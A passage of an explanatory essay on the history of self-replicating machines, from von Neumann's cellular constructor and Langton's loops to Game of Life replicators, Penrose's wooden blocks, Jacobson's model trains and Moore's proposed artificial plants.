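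Cells can also build and erase other cells. A pulse that enters a blank cell sensitises it. The cell then changes at every step, depending on whether another pulse arrives, until it becomes one of nine finished types. If 1 is a pulse and 0 is a step without one, 10000 makes an ordinary transmission cell that points right, 1011 makes a special one that points right, and 1111 makes a confluent cell. A special pulse erases an ordinary transmission cell or a confluent cell, making it blank again, and an ordinary pulse does the same to a special transmission cell.

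The constructing arm uses both abilities. It consists of two parallel lines of cells, one ordinary and one special, that grow out of the machine across blank space, so both kinds of pulse are always available at the tip. Von Neumann had started with a single line, which the machine would have had to convert from one kind to the other whenever it needed to erase something. The longer the arm, the longer this would have taken. With two lines, each movement of the arm takes a sequence of at most 47 steps, however long the arm is.

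To build a new machine, the arm first reaches to the top left corner of the site. It extends to the right and then pulls back, leaving two rows of finished cells. It repeats this until the machine is complete. All the new cells are at rest, because a half-finished machine that was already running could interfere with the building. Finally, the arm sends a pulse to start the machine and withdraws.

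Most of this procedure comes from four pages of von Neumann's rough notes. His manuscript ends before he finished designing the unit that reads and writes the description, and it contains errors that spread from one component to the next. Burks corrected them and showed how to complete the design, but he did not lay out the whole machine cell by cell.

### How large it turned out to be

An early estimate put the machine and its description at about 200,000 cells. Nobody had a complete working version until the 1990s. Before then, James Thatcher completed and simplified parts of the constructor, and Edgar Codd found a rule with fewer states, although his machine had a more complicated structure (Pesavento, 1995, *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*).

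Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili produced the first full implementation. They added three states to the original 29 so that signals could cross more easily. William Buckley published a version in 2008 that needs only the original 29. These are some of the main designs:

| Year | Cell states | Cells in the machine | Cells in the description | Steps per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 32 | 6,329 | 145,315 | 63 billion |
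| 2007 | 32 | 5,313 | 56,325 | 9.6 billion |
| 2008 | 29 | 18,589 | 294,844 | 261 billion |
| 2012 | 32 | 3,957 | 8,920 | 180 million |

The description shrank mainly because designers found more compact codes. The three extra states also helped by moving some of the machine's work into the grid's rule. The fuse robots involve the same trade-off to a much greater degree.

At 1,000 steps a second, the 1995 machine would need about two years to copy itself, and its designers had not seen it do so when they published it. The simulator Golly now includes that design and a complete 29-state replicator. Golly stores how patterns develop and reuses the results, so the 1995 machine can copy itself in minutes on a desktop computer.

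These machines multiply much more slowly than Cookling's crabs. The 1995 machine does not return to its original state after copying itself, so it makes only one copy. If every machine makes one copy and stops, the total goes 1, 2, 3, 4. Von Neumann also sketched a machine that keeps reproducing, but it has to place each offspring clear of all the others and of their building arms. Even with perfect spacing, the population cannot keep doubling forever, because nothing on the grid travels faster than one cell per step. The area a family of machines can reach therefore grows only with the square of the time.

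### What he left out

Von Neumann said that by starting from ready-made parts he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and that it might be the more important half. His floating machine assembles parts but makes none, so unlike the crabs it lacks production closure. On the grid, the distinction between making and assembling parts hardly applies, because a blank cell can become any kind of component without consuming any resources, and there are always more blank cells.

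He also left out energy. He meant to ignore fuel in his first design and perhaps add a battery to the list of parts later. In the grid version, pulses circulate indefinitely without needing a source of energy.

The constructor also cannot repair itself or work around faults, although von Neumann had thought a good deal about unreliable machines. In the Illinois lectures he pointed out that an organism keeps working despite errors, bypassing faulty regions and dealing with them later. In separate work he showed how to build reliable machines from unreliable components, but his method requires many more components. In Shannon's example, reducing the failure rate from one in 200 operations to one in 10²⁰ takes about 60,000 times as many.

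The constructor also needs the cells around it to be inactive. Von Neumann expected unpredictable malfunctions if its arm ran into another active machine. Unlike the crabs, it cannot safely take another machine apart and reuse the pieces. The grid provides the parts and energy, the machine carries its own description, and replication stops when the machine meets an obstacle or suffers a serious error.

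### Replication or the growth of complexity

Readers disagree about what von Neumann was trying to show. Some think he wanted to prove that a machine can copy itself. The 1966 book encourages this view because its title refers to self-reproduction and most of its pages describe the design of one machine. If that was his aim, the design is needlessly large, and later researchers such as Codd and Langton improved on it by finding simpler replicators.

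Taylor and Dorin think von Neumann saw reproduction and evolution as a way to get machines complex enough to solve difficult practical problems, and they complain that some other accounts neglect his interest in evolution. *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* similarly describes him as asking how complicated machines could evolve from simple ones.

The lectures support this second view. Von Neumann began with the puzzle of machines that produce simpler machines, and he suggested requiring heritable changes to rule out growing crystals. But he made little progress on evolution itself. His manuscript lists it as the last of five questions and offers only a few remarks, partly because he had no clear definition of what makes one machine more efficient than another.

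Von Neumann needed a universal constructor to explain how machines could become more complex. A, B and C can stay the same while the description of F changes, and every version of the machine can still reproduce. A line of machines could therefore go from a simple F to a very complicated one through small inherited changes, without needing a new way to reproduce. This answers his original puzzle by showing that such a path exists, but it doesn't show that random errors would ever produce the right changes. In the grid machines, most disturbances destroy the pattern.

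McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp write in *Who Needs Genomes?* that significant questions remain about the specific benefits of reproducing with a separate description.

### The comparison with DNA

Living cells also use one description in two ways. A cell reads its DNA to make proteins, and it copies all of its DNA before it divides. This copying is a close match for von Neumann's copying step, B, because it provides the offspring with a description. *Go Forth* instead matches B to transcription, in which a cell copies a stretch of DNA into RNA, but that match is less close because transcription is the first stage of reading a gene.

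Von Neumann made the comparison himself in 1948, when he said that the description roughly does the job of a gene and that B performs the basic act of reproduction by duplicating the genetic material. He had the logic of reproduction right before anyone knew how cells copy genes. Oswald Avery and his colleagues had found evidence in 1944 that genes are made of DNA, but James Watson and Francis Crick did not work out its structure until 1953.

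Von Neumann also saw that the comparison with genes fails in one respect, because his description specifies every part of the machine, while a gene probably contains only general cues and much of the rest comes from the organism around it. He thought the simplification that cues allow was important, and that nobody would really understand natural reproduction without explaining it.

The biologist Sydney Brenner, who helped work out how cells read genes, admired the lecture and retold its argument in an interview for Web of Stories. He contrasted it with *What Is Life?* (1944), in which the physicist Erwin Schrödinger described chromosomes as both the plan and the builder. Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* quotes Brenner's objection that the code only describes the machinery that carries it out, which in von Neumann's terms means that Schrödinger had confused A with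 its description.

Von Neumann's constructor had little influence on biology. The 1948 lecture came out in a volume about the brain and behaviour, where few people working on genes would have looked, and the detailed design did not appear until 1966. By then biologists had worked out most of the genetic code by experiment.

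## Smaller replicators in cellular automata, from Codd to the Game of Life

Von Neumann showed that a universal constructor can copy itself, but not that a machine has to be a universal constructor to do so. Later designers tried to find out how much of his machinery they could remove. The smaller their machines became, the harder it was to tell whether the machine or the grid's rule was doing the copying.

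### Codd's eight states

Edgar Codd, the English computer scientist who later invented the relational database, took up the problem as a graduate student at the University of Michigan. The story goes that when a fellow student praised von Neumann's 29-state machine in a pub, Codd bet him a beer that far fewer states would be enough. Codd published an eight-state design in 1968.

Codd's machine consists mostly of paths. A path is a line of cells in state 1 with walls of state 2 on either side, and signals travel along it. Each signal is a cell in state 4, 5, 6 or 7 with a blank cell behind it, and the position of the blank cell sets the signal's direction. Where a path forks, a signal splits into two copies. Certain sequences of signals make the end of a path grow, shrink or turn, so a path can also serve as a constructing arm.

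Codd argued that eight states are enough for a machine that can carry out any computation and build any pattern of resting cells described on its tape. Like von Neumann's machine, it can therefore copy itself when the tape describes its own pattern. Codd never laid out the complete machine, and Hutton (2010), in *Codd's Self-Replicating Computer*, calls Codd's work basically an existence proof. Hutton built the machine forty years later. According to the paper's abstract, four problems in Codd's specification would have stopped the machine from working, but minor changes to the design and the rule fixed them all.

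Hutton's version of Codd's machine has 284 million cells. The simulator Golly runs it at 50 million steps a second, and at that speed it would take about 1,000 years to copy itself. The 1995 version of von Neumann's machine has only about 150,000 cells. Most of the difference comes from Codd's layout rather than his use of fewer states, since John Devore's 1973 design uses a slightly altered version of Codd's rule and has about 95,000 cells.

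### Langton's loop

Von Neumann had asked what organisation is sufficient for a machine to reproduce, and Langton (1984), in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*, asked what organisation is necessary. He started from a small component that Codd had used as a clock, a closed loop with a side path. A signal goes round the loop for ever and sends a copy of itself down the side path on every lap. Langton realised that such a loop could store a whole program, so the machine did not need a tape, an arm to read it or circuits to decode it.

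This is his loop at the start. Wall cells are #, path cells are dots, and F and L are signals, each with a blank behind it.

```
 ########
#.F .L .L#
# ###### #
#F#    #.#
#.#    #.#
# #    #.#
#F#    #.#
#.######.#####
# F. F. F.....#
 #############
```

The signals travel anticlockwise, and the arm sticks out at the bottom right. Copying goes like this:

1. At the fork, each signal splits. One copy stays in the loop and the other goes down the arm.
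2. Each F that reaches the end of the arm makes it one cell longer. The two Ls then turn it left. One full set of signals therefore builds one side and one corner.
3. After three left turns the arm runs into its own side and joins it, closing a second loop with a set of signals inside.
4. Signals collide at the join and produce two new ones. One withdraws the connection and starts a new arm on the parent's next side. The other starts an arm on the daughter.

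The loops separate at step 128, and at step 151 the daughter is exactly what the parent was at the start.

Because the loop is square, its description has to cover only a quarter of it. Codd's rule takes a sequence of six cells to lengthen a path by one, so a loop could not hold even the instructions for building one of its own sides. Langton changed the rule so that a single signal could lengthen the path, but the machine could no longer build whatever its designer liked. The loop fits in a rectangle of 10 by 15 cells, 86 of which are not blank.

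When another loop is in its way, a loop retracts its arm and blocks its own signal path. The block erases the signals one by one, leaving the loop empty and permanently inactive. A colony therefore grows like a coral reef, with live loops around the rim and dead ones in the middle. Because the grid provides the cells and energy, the loops can run out only of space.

### Is it really copying itself?

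Under some rules every pattern multiplies, as the row of on and off cells showed, so the copying is due to the rule rather than the pattern. Goucher (2018), in *Fully self-directed replication*, remarks that one such rule, which Edward Fredkin devised, would copy a photograph of Fredkin.

Researchers had usually excluded such cases by counting only universal constructors. Langton objected that this also excludes every living thing, since nobody has shown that any organism is a universal constructor, and the first replicating molecules almost certainly were not. He required only that a replicator both follow its description and copy it, which his loop does. The end of the loop's arm carries out the signals that make up the description, and the fork copies them without interpreting them.

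John Byl, a mathematician in Canada, then showed that a much smaller loop could meet this criterion. He removed the inner wall, used one signal for a left turn where Langton had used two, and reduced the loop to 12 cells, which copy themselves in 25 steps. He published two versions in 1989. *Self-Reproduction in Small Cellular Automata* describes one with six states and 57 rules, and *On Cellular Automata and the Origin of Life* describes one with seven states and 43 rules. By Byl's count, Langton's loop needs 108 rules when default rules are used to shorten the list in the same way.

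The second paper was a reply to Robert Newman, who had assumed that Langton's loop was close to the smallest possible replicator. Newman treated its cells and rules as atoms falling together at random, and calculated that the whole universe would need about 10¹³⁹ years to produce one. He took this as evidence that life was designed. The same method gives far less than a second for Byl's loop. Byl also thought it very unlikely that life arose by chance, but he wanted better evidence than Newman's calculation. He asked whether the rules belonged in the calculation, because the laws of physics are fixed and do not have to assemble by chance.

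Strictly speaking, Byl's loop meets Langton's criterion, because the arm carries out the signals in the loop's description and the fork copies them. In the seven-state version, the description consists of four cells, which hold two signals that extend the arm, one empty piece of path and one signal for a left turn. But Goucher points out that no Byl loop can have any other description. With Langton's loop, lengthening each side by a few cells and adding the same number of F signals produces a larger loop that also copies itself.

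I think that difference matters more than whether the loop reads its description. If only one description works, it carries no information, and a single "start" signal could replace it under a suitable rule. Sayama and Nehaniv have similar doubts about the minimal loops. They suspect that only people who know how researchers arrived at these loops can see their complexity.

Langton's loop is less trivial than Byl's, but most of the information it needs to copy itself is still in the rule rather than in the loop's description. Goucher measures a rule by the number of bits needed to list the next state for every distinct neighbourhood. Langton's rule takes 25,056 bits, while the loop's description is eight signals of four possible kinds, or 16 bits. Most of the rule's entries are never used while a loop copies itself, but Langton had to specify 219 entries, many expressly to make loops work.

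### Loops that evolve

Langton's loops make only exact copies, so they lack the heritable variation that von Neumann required and cannot evolve. Hiroki Sayama set out to make loops that could evolve. In 1998 he added a ninth state that spreads through a damaged or blocked loop and erases it, which clears space for new loops. In 1999 he rewrote the rule so that loops could survive many of their collisions, and he called the result evoloops.

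Variation comes from collisions between loops, which can add, remove or rearrange signals. If an altered loop still works, its daughters inherit the altered signals. The program uses no random numbers, so the same starting pattern always produces the same evolutionary history. Loops that copy themselves faster end up occupying more of the grid, even though the program contains no measure of success.

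Selection favoured small evoloops because a shorter description takes less time to travel around the loop and a smaller daughter needs less room. The loops shrank over the generations until only the smallest that could still reproduce were left. On Dneprov's island the giant crabs won because crabs could eat each other, whereas an evoloop gains only space from a loop it destroys.

Sayama and Nehaniv report that a later study recorded the signals of every loop in these simulations and found far more variety than expected, with changes continuing long after the loops had reached their minimum size. But nothing much more complicated evolved. Nearly all evolving systems of this kind come to be dominated by one or a few species, and nobody has a general way to prevent it. Changing the environment helps, though perhaps not indefinitely.

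Evoloops have a source of variation but little scope for using it. Von Neumann's constructor has much more scope, since its description can specify almost anything, but nothing on its grid ever alters the description. When Yinusa and Nehaniv altered the description by hand in 2011, some changes stopped reproduction, some made no difference, and some led to more complex descendants. Sayama and Nehaniv list evolution in a population of universal constructors among the open problems.

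### The Game of Life

In John Conway's Game of Life, published in 1970, each cell is either on or off, and its neighbours are the eight cells around it. The rule fits in 18 bits. An off cell turns on if exactly three neighbours are on. An on cell stays on if two or three neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off.

Fredkin's rule is as short as Conway's, but it copies patterns trivially. Under Conway's rule, ordinary patterns do not multiply. They usually die out or settle into still or flickering debris, sometimes throwing off gliders, five-cell patterns that move diagonally. A replicator in Life therefore has to get its copying ability from its own structure.

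Conway sketched a universal constructor for Life, but nobody has built it. The first big advance came in 2010, when Andrew Wade made a pattern called Gemini that travels by building new machinery ahead of itself and demolishing the old. Its instructions are streams of gliders, and the distances between the gliders encode what to build. The blog post *Replicator Redux* (2013) explains that Gemini is not a replicator, because there is only ever one copy of the streams.

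Dave Greene, writing as dvgrn in *Geminoid Challenge* (2013), announced a Game of Life pattern that copies its own stream of gliders. It starts with 290,096 live cells, nearly all of them in gliders, and takes 237,228,340 steps to make a copy 256 cells to the north. The gliders serve as instructions for building the new machinery during the first half of that time, and the parent copies them into the new machine during the second. Von Neumann's design uses its description in the same two ways, but it relies on special cells that the Game of Life lacks. At one millimetre per cell, a picture of Greene's pattern would be almost 15 km wide, according to LifeWiki's *Linear propagator*.

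LifeWiki calls it "arguably" the first replicator in Life. Its status is debatable because each parent makes only one copy, which then blocks it from making more. Greene came to prefer the name "linear propagator", reserving "replicator" for patterns that can make several copies. Goucher's 2018 pattern meets that stricter definition, since it can build up to four copies of itself before it self-destructs. *Continuous Game of Life*, a 2026 paper discussed below, overlooks both patterns when it states that nobody has found a finite self-replicating machine in Life.

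The table compares the main designs, using Goucher's measure of rule size.

| Replicator | States | Rule size (bits) | Cells | Can build other machines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's, 1995 version | 32 | 167,772,160 | 151,644 | Yes |
| Codd's, as Hutton built it | 8 | 25,056 | 284 million | Yes |
| Devore's | 8 | 25,056 | 94,794 | Yes |
| Langton's loop | 8 | 25,056 | 86 | No |
| Byl's loop, seven-state version | 7 | about 12,000 | 12 | No |
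| Greene's | 2 | 18 | 290,096 (live only) | Yes |

Devore's machine and Langton's loop have rules of the same size, so the factor of about 1,100 between them is roughly the price of being able to build other things. Greene's machine has only about twice as many cells as the 1995 one, although its rule is nine million times smaller. (It spreads them over a far larger area.)

Greene's result matters because he could not adjust the rule. Langton had rewritten Codd's signals until a loop fitted, and a sceptic could say that he had built replication into the rule. Conway's rule has no arms, walls or signals, although he did hope for something like this, since he was looking for a simpler setting for von Neumann's idea. Replication evidently doesn't need a world made for the purpose, but it did take a great deal of design, and Greene relied on components that Life enthusiasts had been collecting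 for decades.

Long before 2013, people were confident that Life contained replicators because it can carry out any computation. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) prove that this ability does not guarantee replication. Their counterexample is a one-dimensional grid on which small computing heads move and mark every cell they visit. A head halts at once if it enters another head's territory. Although each head can carry out any computation, it cannot pass instructions to another, so no working pattern can multiply. The proof uses a very weak definition of replication, which makes the negative result stronger. Life does contain replicators, because it can also simulate every other two-dimensional cellular automaton, including those with replicators, and Cotler and colleagues prove that this stronger ability is enough.

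So universal construction is sufficient for replication but not necessary, as Langton said, and universal computation is neither.

### Replicators that nobody designed

The Game of Life is one of 262,144 two-state rules that depend only on a cell's own state and how many of its eight neighbours are on. *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram* (Yin, 2026) tested all of them from random starting patterns. In 20,152 rules, or 7.69 per cent, the number of copies of some pattern kept growing.

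That figure is too high. Life counts as a positive case, but Greene's machine is far too large for the 64-by-64 grid used in the runs. The test almost certainly picked up common debris that had formed independently in several places. Yin therefore adds a stricter test, which places a pattern alone on an empty grid, checks that it multiplies, and then deletes single cells. If at least half the deletions stop the copying, the pattern's structure evidently matters. Fredkin's rule would fail because it copies the damaged pattern just as readily. An estimated 1.56 per cent of rules, or about 4,100, pass.

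One of them is HighLife, which differs from Life only in that an off cell also turns on if it has six live neighbours. This change allows a small replicator that has no separate description to read or copy. Replicators of this kind therefore seem fairly common, but the test doesn't show whether their copies could inherit a change.

Some rules produce replicators from scattered live cells without anyone drawing a pattern first. Yang (2023), in *Self-Replicating Hierarchical Structures Emerge in a Binary Cellular Automaton*, describes a two-state rule called Outlier in which small clusters form and duplicate themselves. When the starting cells are sparse enough, the clusters join into larger formations that also duplicate. The rule itself, however, came from an automated search for rules that encourage open-ended evolution.

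Other researchers let each cell take any value in a range instead of a distinct state. The resulting patterns look much more like living things. *Continuous Game of Life* (2026) presents units with a nucleus and a shell that divide, and sometimes die, rather like biological cells. Sayama and Nehaniv reviewed such systems in 2024 and found that most could replicate but not properly evolve. *Flow-Lenia* (2025) is an attempt to solve this problem. Each pattern carries its own version of the update rule, so patterns following different rules can compete on one grid. The system also keeps the total matter fixed, so a pattern can grow only by taking matter from somewhere else, much as Dneprov's crabs did once the ingots were gone.

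## Penrose's wooden blocks and Jacobson's model trains

In the late 1950s Lionel Penrose in London and Homer Jacobson in New York each built a small machine that could copy itself from solid parts. Unlike patterns on a grid, which never run out of cells and don't have to be pushed into place, solid parts have to meet, face the right way and stick together, all of which takes energy. Both men were interested in how simple the first living things could have been.

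Penrose was best known for his research on human genetics and intellectual disability. His son Roger recalled that his father often made working models to clarify his ideas and enjoyed building things out of wood. Penrose thought von Neumann's machine was the wrong place to start. Freitas and Merkle quote his complaint that it would need at least 32,000 parts, a figure he took from an article by the mathematician John Kemeny. Penrose (1959) wrote in *Scientific American* that he and Roger had instead looked for simple bricks that could make up a self-reproducing machine, without ready-made wheels or photoelectric cells.

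### Two kinds of block

Taylor and Dorin's chapter *From Idea to Reality* lists the rules Penrose set himself. The units had to be as simple and of as few kinds as possible, and the same units had to be able to form at least two different self-reproducing structures. Each structure could form only if one like it was already there as a seed.

The first device, which father and son described in *Nature* in June 1957, has two kinds of block, A and B, cut from plywood or vulcanite (a hard rubber). They stand in a row in a channel too low for one block to get past another. Shaking the channel from side to side knocks the loose blocks together but never links them. If one A is already hooked to a B, the same shaking produces more A-B pairs. Starting with a B-A pair instead produces more B-A pairs from the same supply.

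This works because the blocks can tilt. The hooks on two loose blocks do not catch while the blocks sit level. In a linked pair, the blocks are tilted and the hooks stop them from dropping back. When the shaking drives the pair into a loose block, the collision tips that block so that it can hook onto a neighbour of the other kind. The new pair stays tilted in the same way and can tip other blocks. Each pair produces its own kind, because an A-B pair tips blocks into the position for linking as A-B and a B-A pair tips them into the position for linking as B-A.

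The energy comes from the shaking. Tilting a block lifts it slightly, and the hook keeps it there, so some of the energy of the collision stays in the new pair. If tilting raises the centre of gravity of a 50-gram block by two millimetres, the block needs to store only about a thousandth of a joule.

The channel limits how many copies can form. Since the blocks cannot change places, a new A-B pair needs a loose A immediately to the left of a loose B. Suppose the seed is at the left-hand end of a row of ten As and ten Bs in random order. On average, an A will come just before a B in only five places, so at least half the blocks will usually be left over. The number of pairs also cannot keep doubling, because a pair touches only the blocks on either side of it and has nothing left to tip once those have linked.

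Edward Moore built an exact copy of the device in 1962. Freitas and Merkle quote him as saying that it worked reasonably well and was very useful for showing audiences the problems of self-reproducing machines. He advised anyone who thought the solution was obvious to try designing the two shapes themselves.

### Five principles, and a machine that splits

Penrose drew five principles from the first device:

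1. Each unit has a neutral state, in which its stored energy is lowest, and at least one activated state.
2. The units capture energy of motion and store it when they form a self-reproducing structure.
3. The structure has definite boundaries, which a growing crystal lacks.
4. An activated unit can pass its state to another unit by close contact.
5. Guides make correct attachment more likely. They can be part of the surroundings, like the channel, or part of the units, like interlocking edges.

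Von Neumann had worked out the logic of reproduction and put off the question of energy. Penrose's principles cover energy and contact but do not require a machine to contain a description of itself.

The fifth principle suggested a way to do without the channel. In a later design, each unit is a column of five stacked blocks with its own hooks, levers and guides, and the columns can move about on a flat surface. Two columns hooked together form the seed. When a loose column joins one side of the seed, it releases one of the two hooks holding the seed together. It also sets a blocking device so that only one more column can join. The fourth column releases the second hook, and the group splits in the middle into two pairs.

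Each new pair contains one old column and one new one, so the original pair no longer exists as a separate object. Penrose's definition of self-reproduction allowed for this. DNA replicates similarly, since each new double helix keeps one strand of the old one.

The resemblance was partly deliberate. Penrose's most complicated models imitate the way a DNA strand serves as a template for its partner, and they can copy chains of any length. They therefore allow far more variety than the first device, which has only two possible seeds. If every position in a chain can be either A-B or B-A, a chain of ten has 1,024 possible sequences.

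Penrose argued that such chains could evolve. Different sequences might do different things in their surroundings, copying errors would create new sequences, and natural selection would favour some over others. In July 1959 he wrote a short essay, *Construction of a Machine for Demonstrating Self-Reproduction and Natural Selection*. The chains in the models he had built allowed for heritable variation, but the models showed only copying, not a population in which some variants outbreed others.

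### Jacobson's railway

Jacobson, a chemistry professor at Brooklyn College, described his machine in *American Scientist* in September 1958. He began by listing what any reproducing system needs: surroundings in which parts circulate at random, an adequate supply of them, a usable source of energy, and a first individual that can assemble the parts into a copy of itself. The first individual could come together by accident or by design.

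According to Freitas and Merkle, Jacobson first thought of a machine with a motor, a plan and a sensor that would search a sort of junkyard for parts. But its motor would have had to pick up another motor like itself and put it down accurately some distance away, so he let the parts drive themselves instead. He modified cars from a model railway in the common HO size.

The cars run round a loop of track with several sidings. There are two kinds:

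- Type A cars, or heads, carry the plan in electrical and mechanical parts inspired by punched cards.
- Type B cars, or tails, sense passing cars and work the points, the movable rails that send a car into a siding.

If the sidings are empty, the cars keep circulating. To start the process, somebody puts a head and a tail together on one siding. Other cars pass the pair until a loose head approaches. The paired head then signals its tail to switch the points, and the loose head runs into the next siding. The pair diverts the next loose tail in the same way, completing a second pair. Then the first pair switches itself off and the second takes over.

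Only one pair works at a time, so each cycle adds one pair, as with the 1995 version of von Neumann's machine. A seed on a layout with six sidings could have at most five descendants, however many cars were on the loop. Jacobson expected copying to stop when the cars or sidings ran out, or when a mistake occurred. Futility Closet's *The Modern Prometheus* (2014) quotes him comparing such a mistake to a mutation, which he noted is "usually fatal" in living things too.

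He also described improvements that he never built. A pair might have more than one offspring, or lay its own points and sidings. Cars from pairs that had switched themselves off might return to the loop, so copying could continue after the loose cars ran out, but only by taking apart earlier copies.

The most important improvement would have made the parent copy its plan. On the working railway, every loose head already contains the plan, so the parent does not pass it on. The improved design has three cars, a head, a body and a tail. Only the body has a punched card, while a loose tail carries a blank one. The parent would perform von Neumann's copying step by punching its own plan into the blank card, which would turn that tail into a body, and send it back to the loop. Later generations could then have inherited a misplaced hole, but Jacobson said little about what that would mean for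 evolution.

Jacobson's article inspired another design the following year. The biophysicist Harold Morowitz proposed a machine made of two kinds of part floating in a tub of stirred water. One part contains an electromagnet, batteries and switches. The other is an electret, a piece of material with a lasting electric charge. Freitas and Merkle describe the cycle:

1. The parent's electromagnet pulls in a loose magnet unit.
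2. The contact closes a switch in that unit, which charges two metal plates.
3. The plates pull in a loose electret.
4. The electret closes a second switch, which turns on the new unit's electromagnet.
5. The two electromagnets repel each other, and parent and offspring drift apart.

Both machines could then start again, so their number could double while the loose parts and batteries lasted. Morowitz did not build it.

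Few people tried to build such machines for a long time afterwards. In 1998 a conference on evolvable systems offered $1,000 for the most original self-replicating machine in any physical medium, but nobody entered. Some later inventors returned to Penrose's approach, including Saul Griffith, who worked on self-copying strings of parts in the early 2000s.

### What the seed contributes

Jacobson admitted that his models were "simple assemblies of complex parts", whereas living things are complex assemblies of simple parts. His organism has only two parts, but each comes with a motor and machinery that took considerable skill to make. Much of the remaining equipment is in the track, which has a system for keeping the cars apart, stops at the ends of the sidings and cutoffs for the motors. Jacobson called these surroundings "extremely arbitrary", because he had designed them so that this one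 pair of cars could reproduce. He thought von Neumann's were equally arbitrary, and suggested rating such models for elegance, with higher marks for simpler parts and surroundings that contain less equipment.

Penrose's blocks would score better. They contain no motors or sensors, and the channel is little more than a groove. But somebody still has to cut the blocks to shape, put them in the channel and shake it. A linked block differs from a loose one only in being tilted and hooked to a neighbour.

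Removing the seed stops both machines, but it also stops the first fuse robot. A better test is to change the seed and see whether the offspring change. With Penrose's blocks they do, since the same supply gives A-B or B-A depending on the seed. The parent therefore passes on a choice between two possibilities. Jacobson's working railway looks far more sophisticated, but it can make only one kind of organism, so its seed pair only starts the process and the offspring inherit less information than Penrose's blocks do.

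Penrose could reply that the first living things also depended heavily on their surroundings. The earliest replicating molecules presumably used outside energy to link smaller molecules that had formed without them. Penrose regarded his devices as self-reproducing machines in their own right, and thought they showed that reproduction and evolution could occur in fairly simple systems, long before anything as elaborate as DNA existed. Jacobson reached a similar conclusion about the first living being, partly by comparing the information in his models with estimates for very simple organisms.

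The reply answers the objection that the blocks get too much help, but it is weaker against the objection that somebody designed that help. The early Earth had plenty of small molecules and energy, but nobody had shaped those molecules to fit together. The blocks also don't show how the first replicator could form, because Penrose ruled out any structure that formed without a seed. Taylor and Dorin note that anyone using this kind of model to study the origin of life would have to drop that rule.

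In 2007 Jacobson retracted two passages from a paper he had published in 1955 because he had decided they were unfounded or mistaken. Creationists had often cited the passages as evidence that life could not have arisen by accident.

### "Out of control"

Penrose's work attracted a lot of attention. He gave a public lunch-hour lecture on it at University College London in January 1958, and in February and March he exchanged letters with Francis Crick about the model's purpose, as the Wellcome Collection's *Crick, Francis Harry Compton* (1958) records. A cybernetics organisation called Artorga sold copies of the first blocks to universities, schools and private buyers. In December 1959 Penrose appeared in a BBC television programme about the nature of life.

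The most alarmed response came from Montreal, where an international genetics congress showed a short film of the blocks in August 1958. On 25 August the *Montreal Gazette* reported on it under a headline about creating a life-like "thing" in a test tube. It raised the possibility of an artificial replicator getting "out of control" and called the implications of the work "tremendous" and "a little terrifying". Dneprov's crab story came out about three months later, in November, according to Taylor and Dorin.

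The blocks on the film could not have got out of control, because they replicate only while they are being shaken, and each new pair uses up two blocks that somebody has already cut. Cookling's crabs are dangerous because they can turn tent rings and tins of food into more crabs, but a Penrose pair cannot make new blocks, even from a plain piece of plywood.

But the headline was about a test tube, where the worry makes more sense. Simple replicators can spread a long way if their surroundings are full of the right parts. Freitas and Merkle compare the blocks to prions, misfolded proteins that make normal proteins of the same kind misfold too. Like a Penrose pair, a prion makes no parts and only changes the shape of those already there. The bodies of cattle and people keep supplying those parts by producing the normal protein. In the 1980s, British farmers used cattle feed containing the remains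 of infected animals, and prions spread through the national herd as mad cow disease.

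## Moore's artificial plants and NASA's self-growing lunar factory

Penrose's blocks and Jacobson's railway cars could copy themselves only while somebody supplied finished parts. In *Artificial Living Plants* (1956), Edward Moore proposed a self-replicating machine that would start from air, sea water and sand, and that its owners could harvest like a crop. He doubted that anyone would ever build von Neumann's floating machine, since it would be useful only as a demonstration.

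### A crop of machines

The first model would stand on a seashore. It would take nitrogen and oxygen from the air, silicon from the beach, and magnesium, chlorine and other elements from the sea. It would get its power from sunlight, through a solar battery or a steam engine. The machine would refine these materials, make its own wires, gears, pipes and tanks, and assemble them into another machine. If the machines were made mainly of magnesium, people could collect the surplus ones and use the metal. Later models might operate on the open ocean, in deserts or in Antarctica.

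Moore expected the chemistry to be the hardest part. He recommended a short list of materials and simple processes, even inefficient ones, because every extra process needs equipment that the machine must also be able to make.

He also wanted the machines to be small, or at least very thin. The energy needed to make a machine grows with its mass, but the sunlight it collects grows only with its area. Doubling every dimension gives eight times the mass and four times the sunlight, so making a copy takes twice as long.

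By a rough calculation, the heavier a machine is for its area of solar cells, the longer it takes to copy itself. On a sunny coast, a square metre of 10 per cent efficient cells produces about 175 kWh a year. Smelting aluminium takes about 15 kWh per kilogram, so this is enough for about 12 kg of metal. A machine weighing 12 kg per square metre could therefore copy itself in a year if it used energy only for smelting. At 120 kg per square metre it would need ten years, about as long as money invested at 7 per cent takes to double.

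Moore judged a population of artificial plants by comparing its growth with that of money at compound interest. A population that doubled no faster than the money would be a poor investment, while one that doubled in six months or a year, after allowing for breakdowns and storms, would be very successful.

Moore guessed that the design would take five to ten years and $50 million to $75 million (roughly $600 million to $900 million today) if known chemistry was enough. Otherwise, it might take decades and hundreds of millions of dollars. He thought it would still be easier than flying people to other planets, though nobody has done either.

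Moore admitted that an ordinary automatic factory would be much simpler, but its output stays constant. If the number of artificial plants doubled every year, one plant would have more than a billion descendants after 30 years. He wrote that people could not let this growth continue, because the machines would fill the oceans and continents. As precautions, he proposed making the machines swim to a harvesting factory, having governments agree on where they could grow, and having each machine copy itself exactly, "at least at the beginning". He did not explain how to stop machines that did not reach the harvesting factory.

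### Zuse's germ-cell and Dyson's egg

In a 1957 lecture in Berlin, the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse described a workshop with enough different machine tools to make every tool in it. *From Idea to Reality* quotes the question that interested him most: what is the simplest workshop from which a complete industrial plant could grow? He called this simplest workshop the "technical germ-cell".

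Zuse then imagined the workshop building a slightly smaller copy of itself, which would build a smaller one still, until the germ-cell was microscopic. Engineers could plant it, supply materials and energy, and let it build back up to full size. He acknowledged that different sizes would need different manufacturing methods, and left that problem to later research. In the early 1970s he built a prototype of part of the scheme, an automatic assembly line called SRS72, but he abandoned it before it could reproduce.

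The physicist Freeman Dyson was more interested in how such machines would affect their surroundings. In one of his thought experiments, a small machine in the American desert copies itself using the silicon and aluminium in ordinary rock, and produces electricity. Its descendants could generate ten times as much power as the country uses. After a bitter debate, Congress lets them multiply, provided that each machine keeps a record of the original landscape and restores it before leaving.

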